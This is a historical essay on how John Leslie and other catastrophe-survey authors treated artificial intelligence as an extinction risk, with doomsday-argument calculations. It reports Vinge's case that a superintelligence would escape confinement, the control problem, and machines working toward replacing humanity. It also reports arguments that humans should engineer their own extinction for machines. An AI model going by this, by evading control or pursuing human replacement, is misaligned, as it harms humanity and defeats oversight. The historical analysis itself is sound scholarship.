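# Artificial intelligence among the extinction risks of John Leslie, Martin Rees and Richard Posner

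## The three authors and the ideas about AI they could draw on

Between 1996 and 2004, the philosopher John Leslie, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner each published a survey of what could end humanity or its civilisation, and each included intelligent machines. None of them worked on artificial intelligence (AI). Their books belong to the catastrophe literature, the books and papers that survey many possible causes of human extinction or civilisational collapse instead of one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its present name, existential risk, in 2002. He defined an existential risk as a threat that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

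John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, published *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* in 1996. He argued that extinction is a real danger and that it would matter morally. He surveyed the threats and defended the doomsday argument, according to which we would be unlikely to find ourselves so early in a long human history, so a short history is more likely than we thought.

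Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist who became Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1995, published *Our Final Century* in 2003 (*Our Final Hour* in the United States). He wrote it to warn the general public that the twenty-first century holds unprecedented dangers, many of them created by science.

Richard Posner was a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a leading figure in the economic study of law. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) he argued that governments and lawyers neglect disasters that are unlikely but would do enormous harm. He proposed using cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents, both measured in money.

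### Surveys and single warnings

Most writing about the end of humanity has concerned one danger at a time. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the study of existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) describe many scientists who warned of dangers in or near their own fields. Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), and Paul and Anne Ehrlich about overpopulation in *The Population Bomb* (1968). In 1983 the planetary scientist Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled a "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests. Sagan presented the argument in a popular magazine before the technical paper came out, to reach politicians and the public sooner.

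A writer who warns of a single danger has to make one causal chain credible, as Sagan did with the chain from war to fire to soot to famine, and can then press for a remedy that fits it. Such a writer may mention other dangers without ranking them. Carson named nuclear war beside chemical contamination as a central problem of the age, but her argument did not require her to decide which was worse. A general survey has to make that comparison, and between dangers supported by very different kinds of evidence. Asteroid impacts have left craters and nuclear arsenals exist, but in 1996 there were no thinking machines to examine.

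Isaac Asimov, the biochemist and science-fiction writer, supplied the early model. Beard and Torres call his *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) the first book-length non-fiction treatment of possible existential catastrophes. Asimov sorted disasters into five classes by how much they would destroy. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), first-class catastrophes affect the whole universe, second-class ones the solar system, and third-class ones the Earth. A fourth-class catastrophe destroys the human race, and a fifth-class one wipes out civilisation but leaves a few survivors. In the *Introduction* to *The History and Future of Technology*, Ayres (2021) lists glaciation, asteroid collision and the loss of the Earth's magnetism among the third-class catastrophes.

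In the foreword to Asimov, Greenberg and Waugh's *Catastrophes!*, an anthology of stories arranged by the same classes, Asimov explained that catastrophes become more probable as they become narrower in scope, so the classes are not in order of urgency. The collapse of the universe and the swelling of the sun are billions of years away. According to Kirkus Reviews, he thought the pressing problems were thermonuclear war, in the fourth class, and overpopulation, pollution and scarce resources, in the fifth. He trusted science and good sense to deal with them, but the reviewer found his optimism strained.

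Machines seem to have a small part in *A Choice of Catastrophes*. The evidence for this is thin. A reader who reviewed the book on LibraryThing mentions that Asimov "briefly covers computerisation" in the fifth class of catastrophe, along with education and the depletion of resources. If the reviewer is right about the placing, Asimov discussed computers as a difficulty for civilisation, not as a cause of human extinction. That would be striking, since he had spent decades writing stories about robots and the laws that keep them safe.

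Later surveys mostly dropped Asimov's arrangement by scope and sorted dangers by cause, with separate entries for volcanoes, engineered disease and AI. Beard and Torres find this method in both Leslie and Bostrom. It allowed AI to be listed as a distinct danger, whereas Asimov's categories were levels of damage. The scientific basis for general surveys also grew stronger between Asimov and Leslie. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and around 1990 the crater at Chicxulub in Mexico persuaded most scientists that global catastrophes had happened. Beard and Torres report that many had until then attributed the mass extinctions in the fossil record to gaps in the evidence.

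### Dangerous machines in print before 1996

The idea that machines might supplant us was old by the time Leslie wrote. Beard and Torres trace the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler, "Darwin Amongst the Machines". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, cite writers in every decade from the 1910s onward who feared that self-copying machines could get out of control or even displace all biological life. Anyone who read novels or went to the cinema could have come across the idea. Four authors had made it more definite.

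The earliest was the British mathematician I. J. Good, who then held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Later writers usually use the term superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention humans need to make, provided that it was "docile enough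 to tell us how to keep it under control".

That proviso contains an early form of the control problem, which is how to make a machine more capable than its makers act as they intend. Good did not develop the idea. He mainly encouraged building such a machine rather than warning against it, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens its abstract with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

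Eric Drexler, an American engineer, imagined molecular-scale machines that could assemble copies of themselves. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) is the source of grey goo, a disaster in which such machines multiply without limit and consume the living world. Freitas and Merkle credit the same book with the first discussion of safeguards. Drexler later played the danger down. In June 2004, the year of Posner's book, the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* announced a paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix against the "overactive fear" of runaway replicators. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler also expected superhuman machine intelligence before long and proposed confining it so that people could examine its results and use them safely.

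Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would succeed us. In a later essay, *The Age of Robots* (1993), he compared the circuitry of the human retina with computer-vision programs and estimated that matching a retina takes a billion computations per second, about the power of an average supercomputer of the day. He scaled this up to ten trillion computations per second for the whole brain, or ten thousand such supercomputers. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate a ten-thousandfold gain takes about twenty-seven years, but Moravec left a margin and expected hardware to match the brain in less than fifty. He sketched four generations of robot, with the abilities of a reptile in 2000–2010, a mammal in 2010–2020, a primate in 2020–2030 and a human in 2030–2040.

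Moravec did not describe this as a disaster. Humanity could be seen as having produced "a worthy successor" or as having transformed itself into something new. His work is thus a source for the idea of replacement, in which humanity ends because machines take its place, whether by force, by drift or by human choice. It is much less useful for understanding how people might keep such machines obedient.

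Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 and drew the conclusions that Good had not. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used the word singularity for the point when intelligence greater than ours drives progress and our old models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome. He allowed that it might never come if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right that machines cannot have minds.

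Much of the essay concerns whether anyone could prevent or contain the event, and Vinge was pessimistic about both. He thought a ban would fail because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that whoever abstains lets someone else get there first. He answered Drexler's plan for confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, the prisoner would surely find a way out. He also didn't expect much from building rules into the machine, in the manner of Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, which competition would favour. Of the four, Vinge came closest to fully stating the control problem.

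Rees and Posner wrote several years after Leslie and had more to read. The best-known addition was "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article by the computer scientist Bill Joy that *Wired* published in 2000. Joy thought some emerging technologies were so dangerous that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

### Weight and independence

Whether the three books matter to the history of concern about AI depends on how seriously each author took the danger and where he got the idea. Here, "weight" refers to the first and "independence" to the second.

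Four things help show how much weight an author gives AI: the space his book devotes to it, the probability he assigns it, its rank among the other risks, and the remedy he proposes. Space is easy to measure, but an author may spend pages on an unfamiliar danger because it needs explaining, and pass quickly over nuclear war because readers know the facts. Probabilities are more exact but scarce. Rees put the chance that civilisation survives the next hundred years at about 50%. Beard and Torres think this figure has little scientific value, and it covers all dangers together, so AI's share can't be worked out from it. The order in which an author lists risks may not reflect how much they worry him. Asimov, for example, began his five classes of catastrophe with the ones he worried about least.

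The remedy an author proposes is probably the best guide to how seriously he takes the danger when other signs conflict. Joy gave readers reason to think he meant what he said by asking for limits on research, which went against his interests as a technologist. An author who describes robot domination at length but proposes nothing may have been entertaining his readers, or may have thought the danger too remote to act on.

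An author's concern about AI is independent to the extent that he reached it without drawing on transhumanist writers or contacts. Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. A community formed around it from the late 1980s, with help from the internet. Beard and Torres argue that the field of existential risk began in that community's outlook, because people who hoped for a vast posthuman future had a strong reason to worry about anything that could prevent it. If a philosopher, an astronomer or a judge with no stake in that future came to fear AI independently, it is harder for a critic to dismiss the fear as a by-product of transhumanist hopes.

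Citations are the obvious evidence of influence. A citation of Moravec shows that the author had met the idea in his work, but a missing citation proves little, because the idea had spread so widely. It also matters whom an author cites. Good published two decades before the transhumanist networks existed, so citing him hardly counts against an author's independence from them. Citations of Drexler, Moravec and Vinge are harder to interpret, because transhumanists read them and took up their ideas; Vinge's essay is now in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*. If two of the three authors relied on the same book by Moravec, they do not count as two independent sources. Personal contacts mentioned in acknowledgements or memoirs can fill some of the gaps in the footnotes.

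How an author describes the danger of AI is also evidence of where the idea came from. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the dangers of advanced AI, distinguish the old fear that creations will turn on their makers, familiar from *Frankenstein*, from what they regard as a refinement of it, the problem of getting a system to behave according to somebody's values. This control problem can arise without any rebellion if a very capable machine is given slightly wrong instructions, since its makers may not be able to correct it afterwards. An author who explains why clever builders with good intentions might still lose control has either thought the matter through or read someone who had, whereas a mere picture of robots taking over could have come from almost anywhere.

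How much weight an author gives to the danger of AI does not show whether he recognised it independently, as Good and Bostrom illustrate. Good worked out the intelligence explosion himself, owing nothing to transhumanist networks, yet he gave the danger a single clause and urged his readers to hurry. Bostrom in 2002 treated a badly designed superintelligence as a grave threat, but Beard and Torres hear in his warning an echo of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher from the optimistic wing of transhumanism. A long and alarmed chapter assembled from Moravec and Vinge would therefore be good evidence of how far their ideas had spread, but not that anyone had found the danger without them. A single paragraph by an author who arrived at the control problem unaided would be better evidence of independent discovery, even if he ranked AI below asteroids.

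## Leslie in 1996: computers that fail and computers that replace us

Leslie surveyed the dangers in the first two chapters of *The End of the World* (1996), "War, Pollution, Disease" and "Other Dangers". Ronald Bracewell, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford University, set out the full classification in his review of the book, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996). Bracewell's version is as follows.

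| Class | Risks |
|---|---|
| Already well recognised | Nuclear, biological and chemical warfare; loss of the ozone layer; greenhouse warming; pollution; disease |
| Often unrecognised, natural | Volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an ice age caused by an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other huge explosions in space; the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
| Often unrecognised, man-made | (1) People's unwillingness to raise children; (2) genetic engineering; (3) nanotechnology; (4) disasters connected with computers; (5) failure of some other technology, perhaps agricultural, on which survival had come to depend; (6) a new big bang made in a laboratory; (7) a phase transition that destroys everything; (8) extraterrestrials; (9) something unknown |
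| Risks from philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

Computers are fourth in Leslie's list of nine man-made disasters, but the order probably doesn't reflect how much he feared each one, since a reluctance to have children comes first. His classification is more informative, because it puts computers among the causes of extinction that he thought people tended to overlook, unlike nuclear war, which everyone knew about.

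The risks from philosophy are unusual in the catastrophe literature. Leslie included them because he believed that bad ideas could contribute to human extinction. Negative utilitarianism, for example, holds that what matters is reducing suffering. Since an empty world contains no suffering, the doctrine can make extinction look attractive. Leslie's last chapter connects nuclear revenge with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Risks from philosophy also matter for AI, because one of Leslie's computer dangers depends on an ethical argument.

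Early readers paid little attention to the risks from computers. Bracewell had a background in electrical engineering, but he mentioned computers only when copying out the list, and he thought population growth was the risk to concentrate on. John Reilly's 1998 review on *The Long View* discussed asteroids, greenhouse warming, plague and physics experiments without mentioning computers. The rear cover of *The End of the World* names nuclear war, holes in the ozone layer, disease, genetic engineering, asteroids and supernovas, but not computers.

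### Three dangers connected with computers

Leslie briefly described the dangers of computers in *The end is nigh*, an article published in February 1996, a month before the book. He turned to them after discussing grey goo, a disaster that tiny machines carrying miniature computers might one day cause. He thought that disaster was probably two or three centuries off, but wrote that full-sized computers "pose the main threat in the near future".

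Leslie was comparing large computers here with the miniature ones inside nanomachines, and saying that the large ones could harm us sooner. Out of context, this can look like a claim that computers were more dangerous than nuclear weapons or engineered disease, but he did not rank computers above the dangers he had already described. He had begun his case for taking extinction seriously with nuclear war, and had said that ozone loss "could really be disastrous" and that greenhouse warming could be fatal. He also gave accidents in particle accelerators about twice as many words as he gave computers.

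Two of Leslie's three dangers involve computers of a kind already in use in 1996. The third involves machines more capable than people. Leslie did not say that such machines were close, but he reported that AI researchers often expected them within the coming century.

These dates suggest that Leslie forecast computers and nanotechnology separately, without accounting for Good's intelligence explosion. If computers overtook humans within a century and set off such an explosion, they might also master nanotechnology far sooner than human engineers would. Grey goo could then arrive well before the two or three centuries were up.

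The first danger Leslie saw in computers was that they control nuclear weapons "to a degree kept secret from us". The secrecy makes the risk hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell which decisions people still make. Borning (1987), a computer scientist, had already asked in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* how far a society should depend on computers whose failure could be catastrophic, and whether the systems used to command nuclear forces could do what their designers intended. Leslie seems to have researched the subject with some care. John Allemang, in *The End of the World*, his review for Quill and Quire, singled out the book's detailed and up-to-date information on false alarms in military detection systems.

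A false alarm is dangerous because a government that believes missiles are coming may fire its own before it discovers the mistake. This can happen even if the computer has no intelligence or aims, as long as people trust it when it is wrong. Leslie had already listed nuclear war among the well-recognised risks, so computer error is another way for such a war to start rather than a new kind of catastrophe.

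Leslie's second danger was that increasingly important information systems "might break down catastrophically". He gave no example in the article, but there were recent ones. Gregory Rawlins, in *Moths to the Flame*, describes how AT&T's entire US long-distance network crashed on 15 January 1990 because one line was faulty in a program of more than a million lines. Five British Telecom exchanges failed for a similar reason in September 1992. Rawlins asks readers to imagine the same thing happening to the software that controls nuclear weapons, which is more complex than any telephone system.

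The failure of a telephone network is far less serious than human extinction. For a breakdown to kill everyone, people would have to depend on the system for something like food or water, have no substitute, and be unable to repair it in time. Leslie's fifth man-made risk, the failure of a technology that had become crucial to survival, is of this kind. His article does not explain how people might come to depend so heavily on an information system, and it develops this danger less than his other two computer dangers.

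### The replacement argument

The third danger is the only one that requires artificial intelligence, and Leslie gave it more space than the other two together. It is a case of replacement, and much of it consists of other people's reasons for wanting it. As he reported them, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computers will probably overtake humans in intelligence during the coming century.
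2. Such computers could be happier than humans and live longer, as well as being smarter.
3. It might therefore be a good thing if they replaced every one of us.
4. At least one expert has announced that he is working towards this.
5. The computers might soon be working towards it too.

Leslie named nobody, but Moravec's published views fit the first three steps well. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, quotes his prediction in *Mind Children* that humanity will be "swept away by a tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Superhumanism*, a profile that *Wired* published four months before Leslie's article, Platt (1995) presented him as seeing the change as both inevitable and desirable. In this account, the robots would keep values inherited from us and preserve humanity by simulating our civilisation in great detail. It is unclear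 whether Moravec was also the expert in the fourth step.

The third step follows from the second only with further assumptions. One is that happiness is equally valuable whoever has it, so a happy machine can make up for a missing human. Another is that humans and machines can't both flourish, since otherwise the machines could join us without replacing us. The argument also assumes that the machines have experiences, because something that feels nothing can't be happy.

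Leslie attacked the last of these assumptions. He wrote that it is "far from clear" that computers, however smart, would ever be truly conscious and so have lives worth living. If they were not conscious, humanity would have given up its future to machines for which nothing is good or bad. He suspected that bad philosophy was encouraging people to overlook this possibility.

Leslie's reply separates intelligence from consciousness, which some enthusiasts assumed would come together. A reviewer of *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books wrote that belief in "strong AI", the view that all thinking is merely carrying out a complicated computation, seems to lead to the conclusion that computers will equal and then surpass us. Anyone who accepts that view has little reason to doubt that a sufficiently advanced computer would be conscious. Leslie allowed that computers might become as clever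 as their builders hoped, but questioned whether they would feel anything.

Others have used the same doubt to argue that replacement can't happen. Joy (2000) recalls a conversation in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would become robots or merge with them. The philosopher John Searle replied that this was impossible because robots couldn't be conscious. *lock up your laptops*, an opinion piece in Prospect, calls this sort of inference a non sequitur. A machine does not need feelings to do our work better than we do, or to take the resources we live on. Leslie, by contrast, thought the machines' success would be a disaster because they might lack consciousness.

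Leslie's reply, that machine consciousness is far from clear, may not defeat the argument. Suppose that the human future has a value of H, that a future of conscious machines would have a value of M, and that p is the probability that the machines would be conscious. If unconscious machines are worth nothing, replacement has an expected value of p × M, and someone who only maximises expected value will favour it whenever p × M is greater than H. If p is one half, the machines' future only has to be more than twice as good as ours, and people who look forward to far happier and longer-lived minds may well think it would be. To answer them, Leslie would have to go beyond doubting machine consciousness and show either that p is very small or that nobody should take an irreversible gamble with everything of value, even when the gamble has the higher expected value.

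If the machines were certain to be conscious, Leslie's stated objection would disappear, though humanity would still be extinct. Derek Shiller starts from almost this position in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, assuming that we will be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose. He argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. He concludes that we should engineer our own extinction, so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives than ours. The point about resources is a reason for humans and machines not to simply share the Earth. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *After The Humans Are Gone*, also argues that we should build intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction, which he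 thinks would be best for humans and for the rest of life on Earth.

Leslie's reply doesn't answer an opponent who has already made sure that the machines are conscious. He would need another objection, such as that it is wrong to kill people or pressure them into childlessness whatever comes afterwards, or that human life has a value that no successor could replace. The second objection would have been awkward for him. Reilly took Leslie's ethics to be a form of utilitarianism, and a utilitarian who counts welfare wherever it occurs can't easily prefer human happiness to a greater amount of machine happiness.

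He may not have wanted to. In the article he condemned theories on which the extinction of "all intelligent life" would be no tragedy, and conscious machines would presumably count as intelligent life. Reilly writes that Leslie hoped for a long galactic future in which humans, or conscious beings they had devised, colonise space. That may be Reilly's own interpretation, but it suggests that Leslie objected more to replacement by machines without consciousness than to replacement itself. If so, proof that machines could be conscious would make replacement less bad in his eyes, and probably also more likely, since more people could support it in good conscience.

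In the danger Leslie described, people choose to be replaced by machines because they have accepted a poor argument about what is valuable. The machines may work exactly as their makers intended. Persuading those makers that they are wrong would help, and a philosopher is well placed to try. In the control problem, the mistake is technical, and better ethics would not be enough to prevent a machine from escaping control.

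Leslie came closest to the control problem in the last step, where the computers themselves begin working towards replacing humanity. He did not explain why they would. They might be carrying out a programme set by people who wanted humanity replaced, in which case nobody has lost control of them. Or they might have acquired the aim against their makers' wishes, which would be a loss of control, but in the article Leslie did not say how this could happen or why it would be hard to reverse. Vinge had addressed both questions three years earlier.

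### Where Leslie met the idea

The best evidence of Leslie's reading on AI is his review of Frank Tipler's *The Physics of Immortality* in the London Review of Books in March 1995, a year before his own book. Tipler, a cosmologist, argued that intelligent life would spread through the universe and control its final collapse. He estimated that computers would match human intelligence by about 2030 and overtake us soon afterwards. They might then colonise space in our place. Tipler regarded them as our descendants, "true persons with a life we had passed on to them".

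This summary contains the main elements of the replacement argument, though Leslie did not present them as a threat. He raised many objections to Tipler, about chaos theory, quantum mechanics and the idea that only observed worlds exist, but he did not comment on the claim that computers would be persons. By February 1996 he listed replacement among the causes of human extinction and doubted that the replacements would be conscious. He may have changed his mind, or he may have had no reason to pursue the matter in a review about cosmology.

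Leslie also cited *Mind Children* in the review. Moravec had suggested making computers out of dense nuclear matter, and these would be 10<sup>30</sup> times as powerful as the human mind. Leslie granted Tipler an even more powerful machine, but objected that it still couldn't gather all the information it would need about the past. He therefore knew Moravec's book before he published his own. His debt to Drexler is harder to establish. Drexler's name appears in neither the review nor the 1996 article, but Leslie used the term "grey goo", which goes back to *Engines of Creation*, so he had met Drexler's idea at least at second hand.

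His interest in extinction had a different origin. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's online biography, *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C*, Leslie began with the philosophy of religion and the question of why the cosmos exists. That led him to ask why physical constants seem to have the values intelligent life requires. One answer is that there are many universes, and observers can only find themselves in one that permits life. The doomsday argument applies similar reasoning to our place in time. The London Review of Books' list of his articles fits this account, since between 1995 and 1998 he reviewed Tipler, Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose, Freeman Dyson, and Martin Rees, all physicists or cosmologists.

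Leslie was thus only partly independent of the transhumanists. His reasons for studying extinction did not obviously come from their hopes. But he relied on enthusiasts, including Moravec, whom transhumanists also read, for the claim that machines would overtake us and the suggestion that this would be welcome. Leslie's own contribution was to treat their hope as a danger, include it in a general survey of threats to humanity, and ask whether the machines that succeeded us would have lives worth living.

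### The later articles

Leslie again included computers when he listed about ten possible threats in the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (1999). The list included nuclear and biological warfare, new diseases, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable". He did not mention computers in charge of nuclear weapons or the collapse of information systems there.

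In the shorter list, Leslie dropped all the natural disasters in his 1996 classification, including asteroids and volcanoes. The part of the computer danger he kept was replacement, along with the point that some people want it to happen. By 1999 he was also citing Rees, though on physics rather than AI. He credited a recent book by Rees with a discussion of the risk that a high-energy experiment might upset a field that fills all of space.

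After that, slight evidence suggests that Leslie gave computers less prominence. In the abstract of *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), in the journal *Philosophy*, he named germ warfare and environmental collapse and referred to the rest as "many another factor", though an abstract with only two examples leaves out most of what an author fears. In *'Doom soon' scenarios*, an article in Times Higher Education, he chose three ways in which humans could quickly become extinct. The headline mentions pollution, germ war, a "scalar disaster" and mistakes with mice, but not computers. When Leslie had room for only a few examples, he seems to have preferred other dangers.

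## Leslie's probabilities and what the doomsday argument does to AI's share

Leslie estimated the risk of extinction from all causes together but gave computers no probability of their own. In the February 1996 article, he wrote that he had at first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at only about 5%, which he called a "guesstimate", and had then raised it to 40%. He explained the 5% by going through the dangers one by one, from nuclear war to computers, without putting a number on any of them. The increase to 40% came entirely from the doomsday argument, as he added no further dangers.

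### How the argument works

Leslie credited the doomsday argument to the Cambridge cosmologist Brandon Carter, who had thought of it about a dozen years earlier and kept fairly quiet about it. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Leslie heard rumours of it from Frank Tipler and in 1989 became the first to state it clearly in print. In 1995 Leslie reviewed Tipler's forecast of computers colonising space. The Princeton astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the doomsday argument independently and published his version in 1993.

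Leslie liked to explain the doomsday argument with lotteries. In one example, which Reilly repeats in *The Long View*, you think it 98% likely that 1,000 people have entered a lottery and 2% likely that only ten have. Your ticket is then among the first three drawn. The chance of that was 3 in 10 if ten people entered and 3 in 1,000 if a thousand did, so the result was 100 times more likely in the small lottery. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, you multiply your odds by that ratio. Odds of 2 to 98 become 200 to 98, and the probability of the small lottery rises from 2% to 67%.

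The doomsday argument replaces the tickets with people, numbered in order of birth. About 60 billion humans have lived so far, so anyone alive now has a birth rank of roughly 60 billion. If you treat yourself as a random draw from all N humans who will ever live, your chance of having any particular rank is 1/N. A low rank is therefore more likely if the total is small.

Suppose that you consider only two possible totals, and that you give a 5% probability to 200 billion humans and 95% to 100 trillion. The calculation then goes as follows:

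- Likelihood ratio: 100 trillion ÷ 200 billion = 500
- Prior odds of the short history: 5 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.053
- Posterior odds: 0.053 × 500 ≈ 26.3
- Posterior probability: 26.3 ÷ 27.3 ≈ 96%

Bostrom works the same example with 200 trillion people in the long history, which doubles the ratio and brings the result to about 98%.

Bostrom (1996) argues in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* that people should treat their own birth rank as evidence, though many feel it can't be evidence of anything because they have always known roughly when they live. He uses a thought experiment that Leslie also discussed, in which someone wakes in a sealed room with no idea of their rank. If they learned that it was 300 billion, they would know for certain that the short history was false. Learning that it is low enough to fit both histories must then count at least a little in favour of the short one, because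 if one possible result of a test would lower a probability, another must raise it.

Gott's version does not use the prior probabilities. He assumes that we observe the human race at a random point in its history and concludes, with 95% confidence, that the number of future births will be between 1/39 and 39 times the number of past births, or between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more people. Bostrom objects that this ignores everything else we know. Gott had applied the method to Stonehenge, but someone whose gang plans to blow it up tonight should not use its age to estimate how long it will last. Leslie's version starts with an estimate of the actual dangers, so evidence about computers can affect the answer.

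### Why Leslie stopped at 40%

Leslie needed a likelihood ratio of only about 13 to get from 5% to 40%, because the odds have to rise from 5 to 95 (0.053) to 40 to 60 (0.667). He wrote in his own article that if humanity ended soon, about one in ten of all humans would have been alive with us. If it lasted for many more centuries at its present size, the share might be one in 10,000, and if it colonised the galaxy, fewer than one in ten million. These figures give much larger ratios of 1,000 and at least a million. With a 5% prior, the first ratio gives a risk of 98% and the second a risk above 99.99%.

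Leslie did not explain his restraint in the article, but he did elsewhere. A lottery urn already contains all its tickets when someone draws from it, but if the world is indeterministic, so that more than one future is possible, the number of humans who will ever live may not yet be fixed. Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, quotes a 1993 reply in which Leslie called this a "potentially much stronger objection" than others he had faced.

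Franceschi illustrates the point with an urn that holds ten numbered balls when you draw from it. Afterwards, someone may add another 990, depending on a coin toss. Suppose you draw number 5. You learn nothing from this about how many balls the urn will end up holding, because you could only have drawn one of the first ten in either case. If humanity's future resembles the extra balls, your birth rank should not change the 5%.

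Leslie thought that indeterminism weakened the doomsday argument without destroying it. The abstract of his 1999 paper refers to a "weakened form" suited to a world that is probably indeterministic, and in *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008) he allowed that the argument might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in such a world. Bostrom rejects this concession in a footnote to his 2002 chapter. There is also a historical case for a smaller shift, since *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* describes a thousandfold shift as an extreme case of what Carter had in mind. None of this leads to a ratio of 13 in particular, and the 40% looks like a judgement about how far to discount the full calculation.

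The book seems to give a lower risk than the article. In his review for Times Higher Education, Bracewell quotes Leslie as inclined to call the chance of surviving five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That implies a 30% risk of extinction, compared with 40% in the article. The words "perhaps as high as" probably explain the difference, since they make 70% an upper limit and the article's 60% chance of survival falls below it. A piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also treats 70% as an upper limit, reporting Leslie's estimate of the risk as more than 30%.

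The two statements still differ in tone. In the article, Leslie wrote that humans may have "little more than a half chance" of surviving 500 years. He may have grown gloomier after finishing the book, or chosen the more pessimistic end of his range for a magazine. In his 1999 abstract he gave no percentage and said only that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the five centuries.

### No separate figure for computers

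Bracewell complained that Leslie had discussed risk assessment at length and then merely told readers what he felt inclined to say. Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically, arguing that the total "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Bracewell answered that actuaries combine risks of death all the time. With a probability distribution for each danger, one can calculate the chance of extinction year by year and the average time humanity has left.

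Bracewell was right about the arithmetic. With twenty independent risks of 6% each, the chance of escaping them all is 0.94 to the power of 20, or 29%, so the combined risk is 71%. Leslie's defence works only against simply adding the risks, which would give an impossible 120%.

However, Bracewell's method needs figures that nobody had, because no civilisation has left records of how often intelligent machines replace their makers. The dangers Leslie described also overlap. He feared computers partly because they control nuclear weapons, so separate estimates for computers and nuclear war would count some wars twice. A calculation would have required him to decide how much of the nuclear risk to attribute to computers, and how likely he thought replacement by machines was. Without one, readers can't tell whether AI made up a large part of the 5% or almost none of it.

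The doomsday argument does not show how much of Leslie's extinction risk comes from AI, because it favours short histories over long ones regardless of what ends them. Suppose that computers accounted for a tenth of his 5%, or half a percentage point. Raising the total to 40% multiplies the probability of each cause of early extinction by eight, including nuclear war and disease, so computers would rise to 4%, which is still a tenth of the total. The absolute increase could matter in practice. Reilly points out that people might dismiss a danger at 1% or 2% but take it seriously once the argument had raised its probability.

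The timing of a danger slightly affects its share. With a population of 12 billion and an average life of eighty years, 150 million people are born each year, or 15 billion each century. A nuclear war tomorrow would end human history after 60 billion people had been born, and replacement by computers a century from now would end it after 75 billion. Even at full strength, the doomsday argument would raise the probability of the war by only a quarter more than that of replacement. Grey goo in two and a half centuries would come after about 97 billion births, so its probability would rise a little less than that of replacement.

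Leslie's concession about indeterminism may matter more. If an asteroid is on course to hit the Earth, that is already a fact, and birth ranks could be evidence of it. Whether people will choose to hand the world over to computers may still be open. If so, the doomsday argument gives less reason to raise the estimated risk of replacement by computers than that of an asteroid strike. But AI is a mixed case, because whether machines can outdo us does not depend on what anyone decides.

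Leslie hoped that people who accepted the doomsday argument would work harder to reduce the risks. Bostrom illustrated this in his 2002 chapter by suggesting nuclear disarmament, a warning system for meteors, care with high-energy physics experiments and a strategy for nanotechnology weapons, but he included nothing about computers.

### Whether machines count as observers

So far, replacement by machines has counted as an early end to the series. This assumes that intelligent machines fall outside the reference class, the set of observers among whom one treats oneself as a random member. If they belong to it, the series continues after the last human, and the argument may give no reason to think replacement more likely.

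Suppose that someone gives a 4% probability to early extinction from another cause, 1% to replacement by machines and 95% to a long human future. The first two futures each contain 200 billion humans, and the third contains 100 trillion. After replacement, the machines bring the number of thinking beings to 100 trillion too. At full strength, the argument changes the probabilities like this:

| Future | Before the argument | After it, if machines don't count | After it, if machines count |
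|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction from another cause | 4% | 77% | 95% |
| Replacement by machines | 1% | 19% | 0.05% |
| Long human future | 95% | 4% | 5% |

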